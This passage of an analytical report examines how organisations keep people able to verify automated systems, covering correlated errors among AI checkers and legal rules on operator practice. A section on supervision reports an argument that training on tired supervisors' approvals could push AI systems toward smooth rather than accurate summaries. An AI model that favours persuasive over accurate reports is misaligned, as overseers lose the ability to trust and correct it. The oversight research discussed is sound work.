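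Those counts are based on ratings of the equipment, and a radar can be rated unsustainable because nobody makes its parts any more, even if its technicians know it perfectly. The audit is therefore good evidence that retirements are making maintenance harder, but it doesn't show how often technicians now certify equipment they should have taken out of service. A trial in which technicians check deliberately misadjusted equipment would be a better test of that.

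The government has since decided to replace much of the equipment. In July 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion for the work, which the Department of Transportation aims to finish by the end of 2028. In January 2026 the department chose RTX and Indra to replace up to 612 radars by the middle of 2028. During the changeover, technicians have to keep the old systems working while they learn the new ones, so the FAA needs its experienced people more than usual. But their knowledge of the old systems will soon no longer be needed, and some of them may reasonably decide that this is a good time to retire.

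The FAA has one advantage over the depot in testing the replacements. It can fly an aircraft along a route, record its position by satellite navigation, and compare that with what the radar shows. This provides independent evidence about both the old and new radars, so testers don't have to assume the new one is wrong when the two disagree. Somebody still has to judge whether a difference comes from the radar, the aircraft's equipment or a hill in the way, and experience with the old radar at that site would help.

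### What can be recovered afterwards

Organisations that no longer have people who can check a system usually try to bring back retired staff, work from old records or hire the supplier. Each of these can restore part of the lost ability.

Retirees are the quickest source of tacit knowledge. A former gauger could walk round the depot and explain why someone adjusted the loading meters ten years ago, which no manual mentions. He could also teach, which may be more useful than having him do the checks himself. But his skill will have faded, and he won't know about changes since he left. Retirees can't supply knowledge they never had, such as the importance of Fogbank's impurity. The organisation also has to ask while enough of them are alive, well and willing.

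Old records last longer than anyone's memory and can be far more detailed. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads between 1952 and 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings in a vault in Denver. An engineer could recover dimensions, settings and past test results from such records. The accountants at AccComp similarly relearned much of their subject from old client files.

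Records alone rarely restore the ability to do the work, because people wrote them for colleagues who already knew the rest. A welding procedure may include the current and the speed but no description of how a bad weld looks as it forms. People have to try the procedure and see what goes wrong. For example, when NNSA resumed work at its pilot plant in 2004, it learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. Such practice takes time, and the organisation needs some way to recognise a good result.

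Suppliers can often restore operation fastest because they have the source code, the spare parts and staff who work on the system every day. AccComp turned to its old vendor, and NNSA drew on commercial companies as well as its own laboratories to solve the Fogbank problem. But a supplier can't provide independent evidence about its own product. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu's engineers to tell courts that Horizon worked, and in the 2019 case the judge was so concerned about evidence from Fujitsu employees that he referred it to prosecutors.

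The subpostmasters eventually got an independent check from someone who had never worked in a branch. During the litigation, the Post Office had to disclose Fujitsu's error logs, and the claimants' computer expert, Jason Coyne, used them to identify bugs that could have affected branch accounts. Other computer experts had the same skill years earlier, but the litigation gave Coyne the records and a judge who would listen to what he found.

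At the depot, an outside inspector with a calibrated tape could measure every tank within a few days, and a meter-testing firm could check the meters against a known volume. They would have to learn the site, and they might never discover why somebody changed the loading meters. But the fuel is still in the tanks, so they could find out how much the depot has without relying on the software or former staff. NNSA had no comparably simple way to find out whether a substitute for Fogbank would work. Before closing a plant or letting its last experts go, an organisation could ask whether outsiders will later be able to check the work with simple measurements, and keep more people if they won't.

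## Can AI systems do the checking instead?

An outside inspector can tell the depot how much diesel it has, but only on the day of the visit. The depot could instead install an AI system to check the stock software every day. If that worked well enough, nobody at the depot would need to learn how to dip a tank.

### The case for AI checkers

An AI checker doesn't retire or get tired, and it can examine every record instead of a sample. A language model could search thirty years of dip books, work orders and emails for the note that explains why someone adjusted the loading meters, then explain it to a new employee at any hour. This could have helped AccComp's accountants when they were relearning their work.

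AI models have also improved quickly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known correct choices. Five small models from 2024 were right 66% of the time on average, and three leading models from 2026 were right 92% of the time. Part of that gap is due to model size rather than age, and the gap was smaller on a second set of 300 pairs, where the newer models were right 71% of the time and the older ones 65%.

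AI systems can be extremely reliable when someone has specified the task exactly. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and 27 of those programs made no errors in a million further tests. The agents were writing programs, not checking a plant, but the depot's stock calculation is much simpler than the interceptor program.

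### What utilities use AI for now

Utilities already use AI for inspection. New York State Electric & Gas uses AI-equipped drones and vehicles to check more than 45,000 miles of overhead line for parts that could fail. Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*, which summarises a report by the company KYRO AI, says this work now takes hours instead of weeks. The time saved doesn't show how many failing parts the system misses. The KYRO AI report also says that Pacific Gas & Electric, which uses AI to monitor fire conditions, has cut the fires its equipment starts by 65% from the 2018–2020 average. But this figure reflects all of the company's fire prevention, not only the AI.

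Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Consolidated Edison uses AI in inspections and to find equipment problems early, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. Other utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). An auditor would need to know what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct" this.

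AI seems to be at an earlier stage in control rooms. California's grid operator is experimenting with a system called Genie, which searches live data for problems before outages spread. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes a machine learning project by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but that project is for planning new connections to the grid.

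Most of these systems forecast, plan or inspect. Few seem to check whether another automated system is right, as the depot's would have to.

How water companies and nuclear plants use AI is less clear. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Constellation and Duke Energy, which both run nuclear plants, have joined a project to assess AI for utilities, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Their participation doesn't show what they use AI for or whether they use it in their reactors' control rooms.

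### How much a second checker adds

Suppose the depot's software misses 5% of errors and the new AI checker also misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25% of errors (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in every 10,000.

This is too optimistic if the errors that one checker misses tend to be the ones the other misses too. Let p be the miss rate of each checker and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Then

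share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. About 260 of the 10,000 errors then get past both checkers, ten times as many as before.

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
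| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even at 0.5, the second checker nearly halves the number of missed errors. But a manager who assumes the two checkers are independent will expect far more protection than the depot has.

A less accurate checker can be more useful if its mistakes differ from the software's. Suppose a gauger misses 20% of errors, independently of which ones the software misses. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of errors, compared with 2.6% for the software and the AI checker. The gauger could miss just over half of all errors and still be as useful as the AI checker.

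Independence also means more false alarms to investigate. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of sound readings, and the depot investigates every flag, it will investigate nearly 10% of its sound readings.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

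Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A depot that bought its two checkers from different companies could still end up with two that make the same mistakes.

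A model grading another model's work tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that models therefore overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Two models may also agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting, and people might choose it too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how often other models gave the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and used a compression program to measure how different the models' writing was. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Choosing models that differ may remove about half of the excess agreement, though the study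 shows only an association.

The leading models of 2026 share more of their remaining errors than weaker models do. In the 400-pair test, Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. These models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models.

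Leading models and small ones shared few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models made many more. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models on their own were right 93.3% of the time.

A common way to express the cost of shared errors is to ask how many independent checkers would provide the same amount of information. For n checkers with an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

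n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

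The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

People also share errors, though Kohli found that they did so less than the models. On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of sentences, while the models scored between 2.2 and 2.5. But people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" were differences of opinion, which would not be true of errors about the level of fuel in a tank.

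The figures are even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' errors on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

AI models' errors also overlap in programming, where correctness can be tested objectively. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that would have been achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from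 one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

In the missile-interceptor experiment, Ron and colleagues found 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which programs written by 27 human programmers also failed on the same tests more often than expected from independent failures.

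Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Voting was therefore very good at hiding the faults of one bad program, but it could not remove a mistake that most of the group shared.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but no one could tell from the vote which model was right. At the depot, someone with a tape measure could settle such a disagreement in ten minutes.

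None of these studies tested AI models on finding faults in a plant, so the depot can't use the correlation of 0.56 in its own calculation. But the studies do give the depot good reason not to assume that the correlation is zero.

### What makes a second check independent

Suppose the depot buys AI checkers from two companies and gives both the readings from Tank 4, where the gauge reads two centimetres too high. Both checkers receive the same wrong number. A better model can't correct the error if nothing else in the data conflicts with the reading, just as a better threshold couldn't reveal the errors that leave no residual.

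Suppose again that each checker misses 5% of errors. Three percentage points of that are gauge faults that don't show up in the readings, and the other two are mistakes that each checker makes independently. Together the two checkers would miss about 3.04% of errors, and ten would still miss 3%.

An AI checker might find the faulty gauge if it had other data. For example, the tank may have a separate switch that trips when the fuel reaches a certain height. If the gauge always reads two centimetres above that height when the switch trips, something is wrong. The switch provides the independent evidence, and the AI only has to detect the conflict.

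The table shows which errors at the depot different kinds of second check could reveal.

| Second check | Faulty gauge | Out-of-date tank table | Mistake by the first AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again, with the same data | No | No | Rarely |
| Another developer's model, with the same data | No | No | Sometimes |
| The same model, with a second gauge | Yes | No | Rarely |
| A worker with a tape and the same table | Yes | No | Yes |
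| Pumping the fuel through a calibrated meter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the "yes" entries depend on details. For example, a second gauge won't reveal the error if the same technician set both gauges from the same wrong reference mark.

Shared instructions can also lead different models to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a specialised decision model had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. They may have done so because all the models followed the same written criterion, which clearly supported an answer that contradicted the human label. If the depot's manual contains a wrong conversion factor, every checker that follows the manual will use it.

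Machines can also collect independent evidence. A drone that photographs a power line collects evidence that the control room's sensors don't, and a robot could lower a measuring tape into a tank. AI could be most useful to infrastructure in this role, because it could make physical inspection cheap enough to do more often. But the drone's software will miss some faults, and another model given the same blurred photograph would probably miss them too.

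### Does working with AI weaken its supervisors?

Many companies that use AI plan to keep a person in charge of it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this plan undermines itself because using AI weakens the abilities a supervisor needs.

The argument for having AI systems do the checking starts with the fact that an agent can produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and people get tired of the requests and approve them without paying close attention. They also start to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it has passed some tests.

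Supervisors who rely on these shortcuts get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they read, so they become worse at both. Mitchell and colleagues add that the system may also get worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over accurate ones, and later supervisors will find errors even harder to spot.

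A clerk at the depot might clear the AI checker's warnings every morning. If he dismisses some real faults as false alarms and the supplier retrains the checker on his decisions, it will learn to stop flagging faults like those, and its false-alarm rate will seem to improve.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that explanations are necessary but say that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust, and that people seldom study explanations closely. AccComp's accountants, for example, rarely asked for explanations.

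A third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability. It also wouldn't solve the depot's problem, because an AI checker could do exactly what the depot wanted and still be wrong about Tank 4.

The paper argues a position and doesn't report a new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from people who used AI to write essays or code, and the training loop is an unmeasured possibility. The argument also applies more to agents that act than to software that only reads records, because a checker that sends the depot two warnings a week won't exhaust anyone with requests for approval. The bigger danger with such a checker is probably that the staff have nothing to practise on.

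AI could give people practice at checking. A simulator could show a trainee gauger hundreds of tank readings in a week, plant a fault in a fifth of them and tell her at once whether she was right. In a real depot, she might wait years for her first faulty gauge. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of practice to help people master skills faster.

Their formula for learning gives an idea of the possible benefit. In the earlier example, a depot that cut its trainees' real work by 90% reduced new learning to 32% of its former level. Suppose it replaces all the lost work with a simulator that is 80% as good as the real thing. New learning then recovers to

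√(0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = √0.82 ≈ 91%

This result depends on the assumed 80%, which nobody has measured for tank gauging. Bainbridge's caveat about unknown faults also applies here, and trainees will learn the wrong volumes if the simulator uses the depot's out-of-date tank table. A tutor that gives the answer too soon may also teach the trainee little, since Shen and Tamkin found that the effect of AI help on learning depended on how people used it. The same technology could therefore strengthen or weaken a trainee's skill, depending on whether she has to reach her own answer first.

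Catalini and colleagues are much less hopeful about replacing human checkers with AI. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. This is an assumption in their economic theory rather than a finding from their own data, but the measurements of shared errors support it.

### Who would check the AI checker?

To estimate an AI checker's miss rate, the depot needs cases where someone has established the true answer without using the checker. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each AI judge's accuracy and to find mistakes that several judges share.

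The depot may need a large set of known errors to test a checker. If the checker catches all of 59 known errors, the depot can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that two checkers together miss fewer than 0.25%, the depot would need about 1,200 known errors, each caught by at least one of them. That is more errors than most depots will ever record.

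Not all of this work requires a gauger. A statistician can select the sample and calculate the miss rate, and an outside firm can measure the true fuel level. But choosing which faults to include takes experience of the plant. Only someone who knew that the gauge on Tank 6 sticks in frost would think to test the checker on a January morning.

A company with many depots might therefore manage with far fewer gaugers. Suppose it has 50 depots with eight tanks each and used to employ 100 gaugers, two at each depot. Five travelling gaugers, each visiting one depot a day for 200 days a year, could measure every tank 20 times a year. Because they would dip tanks every working day, their skills might stay sharper than those of 100 people who mostly watched screens.

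This works because a tape gives a clear answer. When the right answer is a matter of judgement, as with the warhead designers' confidence in a new material, the people who validate the checker need most of the expertise it was supposed to replace. Track inspection falls in between, because anyone with the right gauge can measure the distance between two rails, but it takes an experienced inspector to judge whether a worn turnout is safe for another week.

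The electricity industry is trying to share some of this work. The assessment project that Constellation and Duke Energy joined, SAFERai.power, comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. According to T&D World, it will produce a list of ways AI systems can fail, templates for recording evidence about their risks, and a free toolkit for assessing them. More than 25 organisations have joined, including regulators and grid operators. A small utility that couldn't design its own tests would benefit most. But a template doesn't supply the evidence, so someone still has to establish the true answers. And if every utility uses the same toolkit, a type of failure it leaves out may go untested everywhere.

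A small validation team also can't replace local staff in every emergency. If a faulty update disabled the software at all 50 depots on the same morning, the five travelling gaugers could reach only five of them that day.

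## What do laws and regulators require of human checkers?

A company that wanted to cover 50 depots with five travelling gaugers would also have to check whether the law allowed it. A regulator could require presence (a gauger on duty at every depot), training (a course for gaugers), recent practice (a set number of tanks dipped by each gauger every quarter) or demonstrated ability (proof that gaugers can find a faulty gauge). Only demonstrated ability is direct evidence of verification capacity. But an inspector can confirm the other three from a rota, a course certificate or a logbook, which probably helps explain why regulators rely on them so heavily.

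A practice floor is the minimum amount of recent hands-on work a person must do to stay qualified. US reactor operators and airline pilots both have to meet one.

### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person who operates a US reactor. To keep a licence active at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*, 10 CFR 55.53). That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job.

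An operator who does not meet the requirement must work at least 40 hours on shift under a qualified operator's direction before resuming the job. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

Operators must work a minimum number of shifts, but a reactor can run steadily for months, so an operator could meet the minimum by watching the screens through seven quiet shifts. This would keep the operator up to date on the state of the plant but give little practice at dealing with faults.

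A separate rule, 10 CFR 55.59, requires operators to practise handling faults. They must pass an operating test every year and complete a refresher programme, with a written examination, at least every two years. The standard programme lists 27 operations and emergencies to practise where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of these every year, including starting the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand and working out how fast coolant is leaking. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunction in an automatic control system, the failure of a nuclear instrument and the loss of one channel of the system that protects the reactor. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant.

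An operator won't necessarily practise all 27 items on the list. Senior operators get credit for directing someone else's actions, and a plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job if the NRC approves.

These rules may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026), which could mean anything from simpler paperwork to fewer required shifts. The NRC plans to issue the final rule on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). In a separate proposal for very small reactors, it asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*). A minimum number of shifts would have no effect at a reactor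 with no operators, so the NRC would have to decide who should be able to check the automation there.

### Airline pilots

eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in a good enough simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing by instruments in the poorest conditions the airline may fly in. Relief pilots on international flights routinely requalify in a simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, and many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

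The rule doesn't mention flying by hand. Pilots usually fly the takeoff and landing themselves, but the autopilot can do nearly everything in between. A pilot who flies by hand for two minutes after each takeoff and two minutes before each landing could satisfy the rule with three flights, for a total of 12 minutes of manual flying in 90 days. The pilot wouldn't need to navigate without the flight computer, although Casner and colleagues found that navigation skills had declined more than control of the aircraft.

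Some smaller carriers, such as charter companies, must follow a slightly stricter rule. A captain who carries passengers must have made the takeoffs and landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls" (eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*). Two pilots therefore can't both claim the same landing, but the rule doesn't set a minimum time for flying by hand either.

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert that cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, as Gan and Gan recount. The alert was only advice, so airlines could ignore it. Later that year, a joint working group of government and industry also recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise.

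In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flight. The FAA had encouraged airlines to provide more practice in flying by hand, but it had little ability to find out how often pilots did so and could not tell whether airlines were providing it.

Congress responded to the audit in 2016 by telling the FAA to verify that airlines train pilots to control an aircraft without the autopilot. A rule the FAA had already adopted in 2013 has, since March 2019, required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly slowly by hand, to fly a departure and an arrival by hand, and to keep control when the airspeed readings are unreliable (14 CFR 121.423). In 2022 the agency issued fuller guidance on manual flying in an advisory circular, which isn't binding.

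None of these measures sets a minimum amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. Given Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding on recent practice, a rule that counted approaches flown by hand would probably preserve the skill better than one that counts landings.

### Pipeline control rooms

The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, has a binding rule on control rooms, which it accused Colonial of breaching (49 CFR 195.446 for oil and fuel pipelines, with a similar rule for gas). At least once a calendar year, and at intervals of no more than 15 months, a company must test and verify "an internal communication plan" for operating the pipeline safely by hand.

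Manual operation requires more than a communication plan, but the rule doesn't set a minimum amount of recent practice or require staff to run any part of the line by hand. A company could phone every pumping station and confirm that someone answers and knows whom to report to, without learning whether that person can keep the pressure within limits.

Companies must train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise. Companies must also evaluate whether people who carry out certain safety tasks can do them and can recognise when something is wrong, but each company decides how often to repeat the evaluation.

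PHMSA's rules also require checks on the automation itself. When a company adds or moves equipment, it must compare the control-room display with the equipment in the field. The comparison would catch a screen that showed an open valve as closed. It might not catch an error like the one on Tank 4, where the screen correctly shows the reading from a faulty gauge.

Companies must also test their leak detection software according to an industry standard. One way is to draw fuel out of the line to imitate a leak. If the controllers aren't told in advance, the test also shows how they respond to an alarm, but not whether they could find a leak that the software had missed, which takes a different skill.

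### Grid operators

Companies that run the US high-voltage grid must staff their control desks with operators certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it by completing continuing education in each three-year period. NERC's standards are binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

Employers must also verify at least once that each operator can perform the real-time tasks that matter for reliability. If a task changes, they must verify the operator's ability again within six months. If it stays the same, the standard sets no date for another check, so an operator's skill at a rarely performed task could fade for years. Companies that control the most critical parts of the grid must provide emergency training on a simulator or something similar.

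These requirements mainly cover people in control rooms, but in Ukraine in 2015, field crews restored the power. NERC's training standard expressly excludes field switching staff. A separate standard on restoring the grid after a blackout covers crews whose tasks in the restoration plan fall outside their normal work, but requires only two hours of training every two calendar years. That seems very little for a crew that rarely switches breakers, though it may be enough for one that does so every week.

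NERC now also requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. This should make a silent failure much less likely, but the monitor is also automated, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm stops working applies to it too.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of duties to many industries. It classes certain AI systems as "high-risk", including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes safety components as those whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure.

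The list doesn't include diesel, so a European fuel depot would probably fall outside this category. The depot's reconciliation software might not count as AI anyway, because it applies a formula that people wrote. The list also leaves out railways, and the Act leaves the safety of railway equipment mostly to separate EU legislation.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier must enable them, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

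Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. A water company, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

Together these articles cover much of what a checker needs, including authority, which US minimum practice requirements leave out. The duty to let people detect anomalies comes close to requiring that they be able to verify what the system does. But Article 14 requires a system that people *can* check, and a supplier could provide one to a water company whose staff no longer know what a wrong reading looks like. Article 26 should prevent this by requiring competence, but as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how to maintain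 that competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that staff are competent to work when the AI is unavailable.

The Act also doesn't prohibit full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen think full automation suits tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to help with. They would require a person to approve each important action when restoring service after a failure. For work between these extremes, such as predicting maintenance needs, they would have a person supervise and step in when necessary. That supervisor has the hardest checking job, because nothing prompts them to look before the system makes a mistake.

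They add that voluntary technical standards are often more precise than laws. For example, ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 standard, covers how to verify that an AI system can hand over control. A company that followed it would still have to find out whether anyone on duty can take over.

The EU AI Act does not yet require a European water company to assign competent people to oversee its AI. That duty, under Articles 14 and 26, was due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as this, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Other safety laws may still require such oversight in the meantime.

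### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice deals with operators' skills more directly than the AI Act does.

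The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may "lose manual skills needed for managing systems during AI failures or system outages". They may also misread the AI's output, or overlook safety information because the AI has missed it. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. They also recommend clear written procedures and AI systems that document how they reached a decision. They add that keeping people involved in decisions helps maintain the training needed in an emergency.

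For fallback, the agencies advise companies to:

- make sure that any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual operation;
- set thresholds for switching back, for example if the AI's performance falls too low;
- plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.

They also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

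The advice about other sensors amounts to using independent evidence, which the depot needs. The agencies recommend thorough testing for the AI but only training for staff, and they don't suggest how often staff should practise or how to tell whether they have kept their skills.

In one example from the guidance, an imaginary company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and the equipment becomes 10% more effective overall. The company could meet all three targets even if its mechanics forgot how to tell a healthy generator from a failing one. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, listed six main recommendations in its press release (NSA, 2025). They include human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms, but not maintaining manual skills.

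Falling back on traditional automation could also hide a loss of skill. If the depot's AI checker failed and the old stock software took over, loading would continue without anyone having to dip a tank, even though staff would still be unable to find the fault on Tank 4.

All of this is voluntary. The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing law.

### Does any rule test whether people can find a fault in the checker?

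The table compares what the rules require. The last column covers faults in the automation itself, including its instruments.

| Rule | Binding? | Minimum recent practice | Test of the person | Faults in the automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Yes | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Every year | Practised every two years in the standard programme |
| US airline pilots | Yes | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Regular flight checks | Training with unreliable airspeed readings |
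| US pipeline controllers | Yes | None | At intervals the company chooses | Companies test the software and compare displays with equipment |
| US grid operators | Yes | None | An examination, then each key task at least once | An automatic monitor watches the alarm program |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | None | None specified | People must be able to detect anomalies |
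| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | None | None | Advice to check AI output with other sensors |

The reactor rules come closest to requiring practice at catching automation errors. An operator who practises with a failed instrument or a malfunctioning control system has to work out that the automation is wrong, and the annual test may include such a fault. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and most of the faults on the list soon produce an alarm or a visible change in the plant, whereas an error like the one on Tank 4 might produce neither for ten years.

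Reactor licences also commonly require "channel checks", in which operators compare separate instruments that measure the same thing, typically twice a day. This gives them regular practice at looking for instrument faults during normal running. At the depot, a similar rule would have someone compare a tape reading with the gauge on at least one tank every day. But channel checks don't measure how many faulty instruments operators would miss.

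None of the rules in the table requires employers to put hidden faults into the automated checker and count how many their staff find without help. The railway waiver requires a qualified person to review the machine's readings, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether that person would notice if the machine began to miss defects. Gan and Gan argue that rules on practice and testing should aim for a stated level of unaided detection that lasts until help can arrive.

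Regulators have some reason to prefer simpler rules, such as those that count shifts, because a detection test needs realistic faults, a safe way to introduce them and an agreed pass mark. A fixed set of test faults could also teach staff to find only those faults. Casner and colleagues suspected that airline refresher training had this effect. A regulator that wanted to test detection would therefore have to keep some faults secret and change them from year to year.

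## How can the ability to check be measured and kept?

The depot can test its staff on hidden faults without waiting for a regulator. A manager could prepare 200 tank records, plant a known fault in half of them, and ask each worker which ones are faulty. As in the trial with the covered screen, workers would judge some records with the software's verdict and others without it. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases for which someone else has already established the true answer.

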